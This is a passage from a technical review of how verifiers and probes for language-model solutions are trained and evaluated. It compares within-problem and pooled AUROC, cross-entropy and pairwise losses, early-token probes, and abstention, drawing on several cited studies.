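This pattern can raise pooled AUROC above the within-problem value. For example, suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct solutions to an easy problem with a solve rate of 0.9, and 60% of correct solutions to a hard problem with a solve rate of 0.1. It rejects 60% of incorrect solutions to either. AUROC is 0.775 on the easy problem and 0.60 on the hard one, an average of 0.69. Pooled AUROC is 0.76, because nine in ten correct solutions are for the easy problem.

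A judge that recognised only difficulty would accept more of both the correct and the incorrect solutions to easy problems. The lack of a trend in rejections suggests that these judges do not rely on difficulty alone. However, they could be lenient on easy problems without it showing, because weak models produce a larger share of the errors on those problems and their errors are easier to catch. As a judge of mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of incorrect solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Iyengar found such leniency in the SWE-bench verifier described in the previous section, and Zhou and colleagues report that the pattern of rejections changes for judges that reason at length.

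### What cross-entropy rewards

A common way to train a verifier treats each candidate as a separate yes-or-no question. The verifier gives it a score s between 0 and 1, and the cross-entropy loss is −ln s if the candidate is correct and −ln(1 − s) if it is incorrect. Suppose that a fraction q of the candidates with a given input are correct. The average loss on them is

−q ln s − (1 − q) ln(1 − s),

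which is smallest at s = q. So the ideal score is the probability of correctness given the problem and the candidate.

In terms of odds, this probability splits into two parts. If p is the solve rate, and f⁺(y) and f⁻(y) are the probabilities of candidate y among the model's correct and incorrect solutions to the problem, then

ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln(f⁺(y)/f⁻(y)).

Only the last term, the evidence in the solution itself, affects the order of the candidates to one problem.

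Cross-entropy falls when a verifier learns either part. If solve rates are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a verifier that knows nothing does best by scoring every candidate 0.5, with a loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A verifier that returns the solve rate has an average loss of

∫₀¹ [−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)] dp = 0.500.

Verifier B from the earlier comparison, which detects errors but ignores difficulty, has a loss of 0.629 even with the best possible conversion of its scores to probabilities. Learning difficulty alone therefore reduces the loss three times as much as learning B's signal.

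Suppose a verifier starts training by scoring every candidate 0.5, and nine of the ten candidates for an easy problem are correct. Cross-entropy pushes the log-odds of each correct candidate up by 0.5 and those of the incorrect one down by 0.5, in units of the learning rate. Anything the ten inputs share, such as the wording of the problem, gets a net upward push of 4. On a hard problem with only one correct candidate out of ten, the net push is 4 downwards. The candidates together therefore push features of the problem in a consistent direction, while the verifier has to distinguish signs of an error from other differences between individual solutions.

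The cross-entropy optimum is still right for best-of-N, because a verifier that outputs the true q ranks the candidates for every problem as well as possible. Trouble arises when a verifier has limited data or capacity and reduces its loss mostly by learning how difficult problems are.

*Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) describes its cross-entropy training as directly aligned with selecting among candidates. The verifier's developers sampled 16 solutions to each training question, using the same model and sampling method as in deployment. The kinds of error in training therefore match those in deployment, but the loss still falls when the verifier learns which questions are easy.

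### What a within-problem pairwise loss rewards

A pairwise loss instead compares a correct and an incorrect candidate for the same problem. Scores can now be any real number, and the loss for a pair is

ln(1 + e^(−(s⁺ − s⁻))).

This loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of contests in which the probability that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths. Adding the same amount to both scores therefore leaves the loss unchanged. Training on the average loss over all same-problem pairs minimises a smooth version of the fraction of those pairs that the verifier ranks wrongly.

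The table compares the two losses on problems with uniform solve rates. Each verifier uses its information as well as possible, and the pairwise loss gives each pair equal weight.

| What the score uses | Cross-entropy | Pairwise loss within problems |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| The solve rate (Verifier A) | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| Evidence in the solution (Verifier B) | 0.629 | 0.572 |
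| Both | 0.457 | 0.572 |

Adding B's evidence lowers a cross-entropy verifier's loss by only 0.043 once the verifier has the solve rate. Under the pairwise loss, difficulty does not lower the loss at all, and the whole improvement comes from B's evidence. This is because the gradients on the two scores in a pair are equal and opposite, so they cancel for any feature that the candidates share.

The ideal pairwise score is ln(f⁺(y)/f⁻(y)) plus any function of the problem. So with unlimited data and a flexible enough verifier, both losses would produce the same ranking within each problem.

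*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) uses the same cancellation to evaluate predictors instead of training them. It fits a conditional logit, a regression that holds the difficulty of each software issue fixed, and tests whether a predictor's score helps identify which runs failed. For one correct and one incorrect run, the conditional logit has the same formula as the pairwise loss.

Difficulty cancels out only if both candidates in a pair answer the same problem. If a developer pairs correct and incorrect candidates at random from the whole training set, nearly all pairs contain answers to different problems, and the verifier can again lower its loss by learning difficulty.

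Pairwise training also cannot use unmixed problems, whose candidates are all correct or all incorrect. If solve rates are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and each problem has k candidates, 2/(k + 1) of the problems are unmixed on average, which is 22% with eight candidates and 3% with 64. Cross-entropy training can use these problems, and their solutions may still show what errors look like. But a verifier can fit their labels just as well by recognising the problem as by judging the solution.

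### Arbitrary offsets between problems

Because the pairwise loss ignores anything added to all the scores for a problem, it leaves each problem's overall level undetermined. Pooled AUROC can then be too low. Consider two problems with two candidates each:

| Candidate | Label | Score | Score minus the problem's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, first | correct | 11 | +0.5 |
| Problem 1, second | incorrect | 10 | −0.5 |
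| Problem 2, first | correct | 2 | +0.5 |
| Problem 2, second | incorrect | 1 | −0.5 |

The correct candidate scores higher than the incorrect one on both problems, so within-problem AUROC is 1. Pooled AUROC is 0.75, because the correct solution to problem 2 scores below the incorrect solution to problem 1. With P such problems, all at widely separated score levels, the two correct-incorrect comparisons across any pair of problems give one right ranking and one wrong ranking. Pooled AUROC is then ½ + 1/(2P), or 0.505 with 100 problems. It can fall below 0.5 if harder problems have higher score levels.

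In practice the levels are unlikely to be random, because the network computes them from the same inputs as the rest of the score. They may happen to rise or fall with difficulty. A low pooled AUROC is therefore weak evidence against a verifier trained this way.

Statisticians who fit a Bradley–Terry model to a single list of items remove the ambiguity with a constraint. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, requires the scores to add up to zero. Applied to each problem separately, this means subtracting the mean score of its candidates, as in the last column of the table. Pooled AUROC in the example rises to 1, and the ranking within each problem stays the same. (Group Relative Policy Optimization subtracts the group's mean reward in a similar way.)

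Centring removes the arbitrary levels but does not replace them with useful ones. An always-solved problem and a never-solved problem both have a mean score of zero after centring, and a lone candidate always scores zero. A developer therefore cannot use centred scores to judge whether even the best candidate is likely to be correct.

Centring can also lower pooled AUROC, because a problem's mean score depends on how many of its candidates are correct. Most candidates score high on an easy problem, so a correct one is only slightly above the mean, and most score low on a hard problem, so an incorrect one is only slightly below it. If solve rates are uniform and each problem has many candidates, centring lowers Verifier B's pooled AUROC from 0.70 to about 0.63 but leaves its within-problem AUROC at 0.70, so the pooled AUROC of centred scores can't be used in place of the within-problem value.

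*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a tutorial, recommends adding a calibration layer when a pairwise-trained reward is used as a probability, for instance to choose which model handles a request. A layer that receives only the score cannot correct offsets that vary by problem, because it assigns a score of 5 the same probability on every problem. To correct them, it would also need information about the problem.

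A developer can also centre the inputs before training. Bulut subtracted each problem's mean activation from the activations of its solutions and trained a probe on the result. With centred inputs, a linear probe has the same mean score on every problem, so it cannot express difficulty by raising or lowering all of a problem's scores together. On held-out problems, within-problem AUROC was 0.490 after four tokens, 0.556 after 32, and 0.52–0.54 later. The probe had at most a weak signal to learn at those early positions, and the evaluation covered only 22 problems.

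### Pairwise and cross-entropy training compared

Li and Zhu compared the losses on real solutions using HSRM, their hidden-state reward model. HSRM takes the generator's last-layer activations at the end of each reasoning step, using line breaks to separate the steps. A two-layer transformer processes this sequence, averages its outputs over the steps and produces one score. Li and Zhu trained it on 64 solutions to each of 500 GSM8K problems or 150 MATH-500 problems. Their pairwise loss averages over all the correct–incorrect pairs for a problem and leaves out problems whose solutions are all correct or all incorrect, so every remaining problem has equal weight.

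The comparison used the same architecture and the same solutions from Qwen3-1.7B throughout. It also included ListMLE, a loss that trains the verifier to produce a complete ordering of the candidates, even though many of them are equally correct. The ranges are standard deviations over training runs with different random seeds.

| Benchmark | Loss | Within-problem AUROC | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
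| GSM8K | pairwise | 0.718 ± 0.007 | 85.93% ± 0.56 |
| GSM8K | ListMLE | 0.694 ± 0.027 | 84.59% ± 1.41 |
| GSM8K | cross-entropy | 0.687 ± 0.006 | 83.91% ± 0.45 |
| MATH-500 | pairwise | 0.620 ± 0.014 | 66.91% ± 0.89 |
| MATH-500 | ListMLE | 0.614 ± 0.016 | 66.69% ± 1.40 |
| MATH-500 | cross-entropy | 0.587 ± 0.017 | 66.57% ± 2.15 |

Pairwise training gave a within-problem AUROC about 0.03 higher than cross-entropy did on both benchmarks. On GSM8K, accuracy was also 2 percentage points higher, a difference several times the variation between runs. On MATH-500, accuracy was 0.3 points higher, which is far too small to distinguish from noise.

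The ranges also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of test problems. The standard error of a single accuracy is about 1.2 points on the 819 GSM8K test problems and 2.5 points on the 350 from MATH-500. The standard error of the difference in accuracy between two losses should be smaller, because all three losses were tested on the same problems, but Li and Zhu do not report it.

A comparison of network sizes elsewhere in the paper gives reason for more caution. In it, what appears to be the same default verifier had a within-problem AUROC of 0.670 on GSM8K, with nearly the same accuracy (85.64%). This AUROC is 0.048 below the value in the table, a larger gap than the one between the two losses, and Li and Zhu do not explain it. Comparisons within one experiment are therefore safer than comparisons across the paper.

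Cross-entropy training may use part of a verifier's capacity to learn difficulty. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it. Li and Zhu don't report pooled AUROC, so it is unclear whether the cross-entropy version was better at ranking problems by difficulty.

The choice of input mattered much more than the loss. All the versions below used Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K.

| Input | Within-problem AUROC | Best-of-8 accuracy |
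|---|---|---|
| Text of the solution | 0.519 ± 0.009 | 82.23% ± 0.29 |
| Activations at the last step | 0.691 ± 0.005 | 86.11% ± 0.35 |
| Activations at every step | 0.714 ± 0.018 | 86.32% ± 1.08 |
| Activations at every step, last four layers | 0.724 ± 0.009 | 86.86% ± 0.74 |
| Text and activations, last four layers | 0.707 ± 0.021 | 86.23% ± 0.60 |

The text version barely beat chance, but it was a small network that had to learn to read mathematics from scratch using solutions to a few hundred problems, whereas the activations come from a model that can already read. A seven-billion-parameter process reward model given only text matched HSRM on GSM8K and did better on harder benchmarks, so the text contains enough information for a capable model.

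Increasing the number of GSM8K training problems from 25 to 500 also raised within-problem AUROC from 0.612 to 0.716 and best-of-8 accuracy from 83.4% to 86.2%.

For models that deliberate at length before answering, HSRM worked better when it used only the final answer section. On MATH-500 solutions by Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, this restriction raised within-problem AUROC from 0.672 to 0.884. Li and Zhu suggest that activations during deliberation may reflect a mistake that the model later corrects. Best-of-8 accuracy rose only from 86.3% to 87.0%. Even a large improvement in ranking has little effect on accuracy when few problems have both correct and incorrect solutions.

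Li and Zhu also compared HSRM with simple scores such as solution length and average token probability, choosing the best one for each setting in hindsight. HSRM was more accurate in 12 of 16 settings, but never by more than 2.4 points, and it was worse in two.

### Scoring candidates together

A verifier that examines all the candidates for a problem at once can also use their agreement to judge both correctness and difficulty. If 50 of 64 candidates agree on an answer, that answer is more likely to be right than one that appears twice. Strong agreement also suggests that the problem is easy for the model. Comparing how often each answer appears can help the verifier choose a candidate, while the overall level of agreement can raise pooled AUROC without changing the choice.

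The Multi-Sequence Verifier of Kim and colleagues passes the activations for the final answers of all N candidates through one transformer layer. Part of the layer combines information across all candidates, part within each candidate, and part across candidates with equivalent answers. The verifier also receives the fraction of candidates that share each answer and averages the log-odds of equivalent answers so that they get the same score. Kim and colleagues trained it with cross-entropy on 64 solutions to each of 224 problems.

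The reported AUROC values are pooled over all candidates in each test set, and no within-problem values are given. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, pooled AUROC was 0.871 for a verifier version that scored each candidate alone and 0.929 for the version that read 64 together. Some of this increase could come from better estimates of difficulty. But best-of-64 accuracy also rose, from 31.8% to 35.4%, which a change in difficulty estimates alone could not cause.

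The AIME results show that pooled AUROC is not enough to predict how well a verifier selects answers. A simple probe and the single-candidate version of the verifier had nearly equal pooled AUROCs (0.946 and 0.947), but best-of-64 accuracy was 49.0% with the probe and 46.2% with the verifier. Because the test set has 448 problems, few of the pairs that pooled AUROC compares come from the same problem, so these pairs hardly affect either value. Within-problem AUROC might not have explained the whole difference either, because the highest scores also matter when choosing among 64 candidates.

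Much of the benefit of joint scoring seems to come from agreement between answers. Kim and colleagues retrained the verifier on Omni-MATH without averaging the log-odds, using a checker that decided at random whether two answers were equivalent. Best-of-64 accuracy was 33.6%, compared with 34.8% for the same design with a reliable checker and 33.4% for the simple probe, which scores each candidate alone. Accuracy with the random checker varied by 1.5 points between training runs, so the other candidates' activations could still provide a smaller benefit.

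Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement in selection to better calibration. Their verifier was better calibrated than the single-candidate methods, but it also had more information for ranking, so the experiment does not separate the two explanations. Among the other methods, better calibration did not always come with better selection. On Omni-MATH, a seven-billion-parameter process reward model had a calibration error of 0.22, against 0.12 for the simple probe, yet its best-of-64 accuracy was slightly higher, at 33.9%. Cross-entropy is still a reasonable choice for their other application, which stops generation as soon as any score passes a fixed threshold. That rule needs scores that mean the same thing on every problem, which a pairwise loss would not provide.

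A model judge can also compare candidates two at a time. *$V_1$* (2026) applies this to a model's own solutions and finds that pairwise comparison selects better programs than separate grading. On one programming problem, only one of 16 solutions was correct. When the judge graded solutions separately, it gave the correct one 8 out of 10 and an incorrect one 10. In pairwise comparisons, the correct solution won most convincingly and ranked first.

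Direct comparison has the same advantage as the pairwise loss, since any leniency towards an easy problem applies to both solutions. But comparing every pair among 16 candidates takes 120 judgments instead of 16, and Landesberg's test in the previous section showed no advantage over separate scoring after adjusting for the extra tokens.

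## What published signals show when tested within problems

In several studies, researchers trained probes on a model's hidden activations to predict whether its solution would be correct. The reported AUROCs range from 0.79 to 0.95, and some of the predictions use only the first few tokens. When researchers compared several attempts at the same problem, they usually found little signal that early. Signals taken near the end of a solution are more predictive, though often only slightly.

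### The early-probe results

The prediction made earliest in a solution comes from David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*. David took 1,500 problems from the MATH benchmark, half rated easy and half rated hard, and had Qwen3-8B write one solution to each, with a limit of 512 tokens. David then applied a linear probe to the activations of the last four tokens at fixed points in each solution. After four tokens, the probe's AUROC on held-out problems was 0.84.

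There is only one solution per problem, so none of the pairs behind this figure compares two solutions to the same problem. The two halves of the dataset also differ greatly in difficulty. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a verifier that scored every easy problem 1 and every hard problem 0 would have an AUROC of 0.77.

When David also evaluated the two halves separately, AUROC after four tokens fell to 0.77 on the easy problems and 0.72 on the hard ones. Problems within each half still differ in difficulty, and the token limit probably widens those differences. More than a third of the solutions (566) reached the 512-token limit, and a solution that stops before giving its answer is very unlikely to be correct, so the labels partly reflect which problems need long solutions.

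The AUROC of 0.95 is from Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They trained a linear probe on one solution to each of 100 MATH-500 problems and tested it on 200 others. The probe's input was the activations at the last token of the complete solution. AUROC was 0.953 for Qwen2.5-3B, but 0.72–0.85 for the other four models with a held-out test.

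Yuan and colleagues also tested activations from only the first reasoning step of Qwen2.5-3B and found an AUROC of 0.787 on 89 solutions. A classifier given the text of that step reached 0.590. They conclude that the model detects its errors internally and conceals them in its text. But the activations also depend on the problem, which the text classifier was not given, so differences in problem difficulty could produce the same gap.

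They ran one check within problems, on complete solutions, sampling five solutions to each of 50 problems. Between 13 and 24 of the problems were mixed, depending on the model. In their table, the standardised difference between the probe's scores for wrong and correct solutions (Cohen's d) ranges from 0.13 for Qwen2.5-14B to 0.69 for Llama-3.1-8B, although their text gives a range of 0.55–0.83. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, AUROC is Φ(d/√2), so the table's values correspond to AUROCs of about 0.54 to 0.69. For a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 14 mixed problems, the difference was in the wrong direction (d = −0.30), but this could easily be noise.

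Yuan and colleagues also used the probe to choose among 12 candidates.

| Generator | Random choice | Probe | Majority vote | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56% | 62% | 75% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 70% | 75% | 91% |

They group this result with three failed attempts to improve the model's reasoning, and conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". That explanation fits the experiments in which they altered activations during generation, but best-of-N does not alter the model. It only needs a score that ranks the candidates for one problem, and a probe with a within-problem AUROC of 0.95 would have done far better than this. More likely, best-of-N failed because the probe ranks candidates for the same problem poorly.

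*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a different design. Reasoning models often reach an answer, recheck it and try another approach, so one long solution can contain several intermediate answers. Zhang and colleagues split each solution at these answers, had another language model label each answer as right or wrong, and trained a small probe on the activations at the end of each piece. The probe's AUROC was mostly above 0.7, and above 0.9 for one 32-billion-parameter model on AIME problems.

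These test sets contain same-problem pairs, because a model can give a wrong answer and correct it later in the same solution. But Zhang and colleagues pooled the pieces from all problems and did not compute AUROC within each problem. Bulut predicts that their results would shrink substantially if compared with a problem-only baseline and evaluated within problems, which is plausible but untested.

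### The same probe on repeated attempts

Bulut tested the early-token result on a public dataset with 256 solutions by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to each of 128 MATH problems. He ran the solutions through a 4-bit version of the model to recover the activations. The 4-bit model's top prediction matched the next token in the text 90.6% of the time. He then trained a probe with David's method, keeping all solutions to a problem in the same fold.

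Bulut computed the pooled AUROC on 1,024 solutions, eight per problem. For the within-problem AUROC, he used all 256 solutions to each of the 22 problems with enough successes and failures. These problems contain 84% of the dataset's same-problem discordant pairs. The table gives results for six of the ten positions he tested, with 95% intervals. The last column is for the probe from the previous section, which he trained after subtracting each problem's mean activation.

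| Tokens into the solution | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC | Within-problem AUROC, centred probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 (0.735–0.919) | 0.496 (0.466–0.527) | 0.490 (0.464–0.523) |
| 8 | 0.678 (0.503–0.835) | 0.481 (0.461–0.502) | 0.526 (0.502–0.550) |
| 16 | 0.586 (0.461–0.706) | 0.495 (0.467–0.526) | 0.486 (0.451–0.534) |
| 32 | 0.561 (0.422–0.702) | 0.525 (0.494–0.555) | 0.556 (0.522–0.588) |
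| 128 | 0.548 (0.425–0.664) | 0.515 (0.491–0.542) | 0.524 (0.504–0.548) |
| 512 | 0.547 (0.428–0.656) | 0.497 (0.468–0.526) | 0.521 (0.466–0.580) |

After four tokens, the pooled AUROC is close to David's 0.84, but the probe ranks solutions to the same problem no better than chance. The interval for its within-problem AUROC includes 0.5 at all ten positions. This is expected at the first position, because a reasoning model often opens with a stock phrase and the first four tokens may be nearly the same in every attempt. If they are, the activations can reflect little besides the problem.

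These averages weight each problem by its number of failures. Weighting by pair instead gives an AUROC of 0.515 after four tokens, with an upper limit of 0.562. Even at that limit, using the probe to choose between two candidates would achieve only about 12% of the possible gain.

The reconstruction explains David's four-token result better than the results at later positions, where the two no longer match. David's AUROC stayed around 0.8 for more than 100 tokens, while Bulut's pooled AUROC was down to 0.56 after 32. Bulut's explanation is that the last tokens' activations carry information about the prompt, which fades as the model writes. The size and balance of the datasets may also matter. Bulut's probe was trained on only 128 problems, with nearly all the failures in 22 of them, whereas David had 1,500 problems and a much more even split of successes and failures.

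The centred probe's best result, 0.556 after 32 tokens, is slightly above the range of 0.47–0.54 that Bulut obtained by shuffling the labels within problems. There may be a weak signal at that point that carries over between problems, but the evidence for it is thin because the result is the highest of ten positions and Bulut ran this analysis after seeing the main results.

Bulut then trained a separate probe for each problem, which could detect a signal even if it varied between problems. After four tokens, AUROC was 0.92, 0.84 and 0.78 on three of the 22 problems, and no higher than 0.6 on the others. In two of the three, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones. The model had apparently answered with little reasoning in those failures, and the opening tokens already differed. In the remaining problem, failed and successful solutions had similar lengths.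 The centred probe, trained on other problems, scored only 0.33 on it, so whatever distinguished failures on this problem did not distinguish them in the same way on the others.

The model failed only 17 to 49 times out of 256 on each of these three problems. Together they account for 84 of the 2,178 failures, so they have about 4% of the weight in Bulut's main average, compared with 14% if every problem counted equally. The evaluation also left out the 106 problems with the fewest failures or successes. If early signs of failure occur mostly on problems the model rarely fails, the main average could understate how common they are.

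Bulut's other test, described earlier, found no clear gain from adding early signals to a problem-only baseline, but its interval was wide (−0.054 to +0.167). The test was uninformative partly because the baseline already ranked all 16 Gemma-4 solutions perfectly, so the early signals could not improve that ranking. For the 17 Ministral-3 solutions, AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.76. Bulut later tried stopping points from 128 to 2,048 tokens and two definitions of success. Including the original test, eight of the ten estimated changes were negative, and every interval included zero.

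Neither test rules out a moderate effect. The models have at most a few billion parameters, Bulut ran them all in 4-bit form, and all the problems are mathematical. He also tested only arbitrary early positions. Zhang and colleagues placed their probes at intermediate answers, where the activations may well contain more information about whether that answer is right.

### An early signal on logic questions

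*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) found a clear within-problem signal early in the solution on a different kind of task. Each question lists some facts and rules, and the model must decide whether a further statement follows from them, contradicts them or is left open. Kirin sampled four answers to each question from Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same layers four times for each token. He trained a probe on the activations from the prompt and the first 48 tokens, leaving out responses that had already stated an answer by then.

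On the first set of questions, the probe reached a pooled AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities. Much of that lead came from differences in question difficulty. Kirin repeated the test on 1,164 new questions and added six facts about each question to the token-probability baseline, such as prompt length and the number of reasoning steps needed. The baseline reached 0.681 and the activations 0.683. Combining the two gave 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109).

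Given a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, the probe ranked the correct one higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs (interval 64–83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. Kirin planned this test before generating the data. In a larger analysis, which scored every answer with a probe trained on other questions, the correct answer ranked higher in 71% of 237 pairs.

The signal seems to come from answers the model reaches too quickly. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the incorrect answer was stated first. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the rest. Bulut's two problems with unusually short failures fit the same pattern.

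Classifiers that used only text ranked the pairs about as well as the probe that used activations. A simple classifier based on word frequencies in the prompt and the first 48 tokens ranked 76% of the 237 pairs correctly, slightly more than the probe. On the 73 held-out pairs, a fine-tuned language model given the same text ranked 72% correctly, compared with 74% for the probe.

Kirin could not confirm the effect elsewhere. On GSM8K, the probe ranked 53% of 253 same-problem pairs correctly (interval 45–61%). On the logic questions with a related model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, it ranked 57% of 102 pairs correctly (46–67%). Both intervals include chance, but neither rules out a useful signal. The GSM8K result fits the hasty-answer explanation, because incorrect solutions there stated their answers first in only slightly more than half of the pairs.

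### Token certainty early and late

Zhou and colleagues provide the largest within-problem test, with 512 responses from each of five models to 258 problems from AIME and GPQA-Diamond. They score each response by averaging token-level certainty, which requires no trained probe. The table gives results for the logit gap, averaged over the three benchmarks with equal weight. "First" and "last" refer to the first and last 1,000 tokens of each response.

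| Model | Within-problem AUROC, whole response | Within-problem AUROC, first | Within-problem AUROC, last | C-index, whole response | C-index, first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.674 | 0.505 | 0.683 | 0.764 | 0.709 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.647 | 0.502 | 0.652 | 0.758 | 0.728 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.656 | 0.489 | 0.675 | 0.776 | 0.721 |
| Gemma4-26B | 0.568 | 0.514 | 0.533 | 0.732 | 0.753 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.529 | 0.491 | 0.584 | 0.668 | 0.701 |
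| Average | 0.615 | 0.500 | 0.626 | 0.740 | 0.723 |

The C-index measures how well a score ranks problems by solve rate. For whole responses, it was higher than within-problem AUROC for every model and all four certainty measures. It was also higher in all 60 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, although the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in only 34.

That comparison alone does not prove that certainty reflects difficulty, because a score that only detected errors would also have a high C-index. The results for the first 1,000 tokens are stronger evidence. Certainty over those tokens has a within-problem AUROC of 0.500, so it doesn't help identify the correct response, but its C-index is 0.723, so it must reflect something about the problem.

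The advantage at ranking problems is less consistent across models when only mixed problems are included. For Gemma4-26B, the C-index of the logit gap fell from 0.732 to 0.498, below its within-problem AUROC of 0.568, though the interval for the difference is wide (−0.279 to +0.168). For the other four models, the C-index stayed above the within-problem AUROC. Gemma4-26B's certainty therefore seems mainly to separate problems it always or never solves from the rest.

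The choice of measure also matters within problems. Self-certainty performed as well as the logit gap, with an average AUROC of 0.615. Negative entropy and the log-probability of the top token reached only 0.532 and 0.528, and they fell below 0.5 for Gemma4-26B. For GPT-OSS-20B, all four measures were near chance, at 0.508 to 0.529.

Information about correctness was concentrated near the end of the response. Using only the last 1,000 tokens instead of the whole response raised average within-problem AUROC for all four measures, by 0.01 for the logit gap and self-certainty and by 0.06 for the other two. The logit gap did best over the last 5% of the response, with an AUROC of 0.651. Removing the final answer from the last 1,000 tokens made almost no difference (0.628 instead of 0.626), so the signal isn't confined to the tokens that state the answer.

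Difficulty, by contrast, became easier to recognise over the first 1,000 tokens. The C-index rose from 0.578 with the first 100 tokens to 0.723 with all 1,000. Zhou and colleagues averaged over everything the model had written so far, which reduces noise. Bulut's probe used only the four most recent tokens, so his finding that the pooled signal fades within 32 tokens does not contradict theirs.

Even the better measures of certainty are a poor way to choose a single response. When Zhou and colleagues selected the response with the highest self-certainty out of 256, accuracy averaged 73.9%, compared with 78.7% for a majority vote over the same responses.

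### Stronger signals in finished solutions

HSRM, the hidden-state verifier that Li and Zhu trained to rank candidates for the same problem, has the strongest within-problem result for activations. They tested it on MATH-500 with two Qwen3 models, which can answer directly or reason first in a separate "thinking" section. The ranges are standard deviations over training runs.

| Generator and mode | Activations used | Within-problem AUROC | Best-of-8 accuracy |
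|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, direct | whole solution | 0.631 ± 0.025 | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | deliberation and answer section | 0.669 ± 0.027 | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | answer section only | 0.736 ± 0.034 | 83.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, direct | whole solution | 0.657 ± 0.010 | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | deliberation and answer section | 0.672 ± 0.044 | 86.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | answer section only | 0.884 ± 0.023 | 87.0% |

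The advantage of the answer section agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that information about correctness comes late.

The 0.884 is less precise than its range suggests. The thinking-mode accuracies are consistent with three training runs tested on 100 problems, and with accuracy near 87%, perhaps only 20 or so of those problems would have both correct and incorrect solutions. The choice of problems would then add a standard error of roughly 0.04, which the ranges leave out. That is far too small to explain the gap between 0.672 and 0.884. Some of the gap might come from solutions that ran out of tokens while deliberating. They would have no answer section, so they would be easy to recognise as failures.

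Results for direct answers also vary between experiments. In another of Li and Zhu's comparisons on MATH-500, the same type of verifier had an AUROC of 0.560 for Qwen3-4B, about 0.10 lower than in the table. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was only 0.537, which is close to chance even though the verifier was trained specifically to rank candidates within problems.

Asking a model to judge its own finished solution may also work well. Chi showed Qwen2.5-Coder-7B each of its solutions to hard mathematics problems and asked whether the solution was true or false. The median within-problem AUROC was 0.911, compared with the 0.60–0.75 Chi found for simple statistics of token entropy.

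Like the other medians, the 0.911 comes from choosing the better direction separately for each problem. It is well above that procedure's chance level of about 0.60, but Chi does not report self-evaluation's AUROC with one fixed direction.

Reversing the score gave the better result on 97.3% of problems, which suggests a consistent direction, although Chi treats it as a sign that the direction is unstable. One possible cause is that the code recorded the score as the probability of an error. If so, reversing every score would work nearly as well as choosing the direction for each problem. However, when the prompt also included three answers from other attempts, reversal helped on only 27.9% of problems, which is evidence against this explanation. The median AUROC with that prompt was 0.865.

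It is also unclear how many problems the 0.911 covers. Chi gives the number as 62, but no whole number of reversed problems out of 62 comes to 97.3%. The only smaller total that fits is 37, with 36 reversed. Chi may have left out problems on which the model gave every solution the same verdict. Self-evaluation doesn't help on those problems, so each would have an AUROC of 0.5, and including them would lower the median.

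As described earlier, Iyengar and Kwok and colleagues tested verifiers of finished work. On code and agent tasks, these verifiers also ranked attempts at the same task well above chance.

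## Decisions that need comparison across problems

Verifier A from the earlier comparison returns the problem's solve rate for every candidate, so it does not improve best-of-N accuracy. It is useful when a developer can leave some problems unanswered. Suppose solve rates are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the model writes one solution per problem, and the developer submits only the highest-scoring half of the solutions. Their accuracy is 75% with Verifier A, but 64% with Verifier B, which detects errors but has no information about difficulty. A verifier that combines both signals reaches 78%.

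### Abstaining

A system that can abstain compares the score of its chosen answer with a threshold. Each problem contributes one answer, so every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer spans two problems, and the appropriate measure is AUROC over the chosen answers. AUROC over all candidates is only a substitute, because the chosen answers are a selected subset of them. Calibration also matters when the penalty for errors is known. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns 0, the system should answer whenever the probability of being right is above 0.5.

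*Critique to Verify* (Yang, Guo et al., 2025) uses this scoring rule and calls the average an honesty score. A model writes 16 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a verifier writes 16 critiques of each solution, each ending in "True" or "False". A solution's score is the fraction of its critiques that end in "True". A weighted vote picks the answer, and the system abstains if the solutions with that answer have a mean score below 0.20.

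A system that always answers has an honesty score of twice its accuracy, minus 100, in percentage points. The gain from abstaining is therefore the reported honesty score minus that value. The table gives results for a solver with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Verifier | Accuracy when always answering | Honesty when always answering | Honesty with abstention | Gain from abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
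| Math-Shepherd, a process reward model | 55.8% | 11.6 | 11.7 | 0.1 |
| Skywork, a process reward model | 57.3% | 14.6 | 17.6 | 3.0 |
| Critique model, fine-tuned only | 55.5% | 11.0 | 20.5 | 9.5 |
| Critique model, with reinforcement learning | 58.2% | 16.4 | 32.7 | 16.3 |

The fine-tuned critique model was slightly worse than Skywork at selecting answers, but gained three times as much from abstaining. A developer building a system that can abstain would pick the wrong model if they compared the two only on selection.

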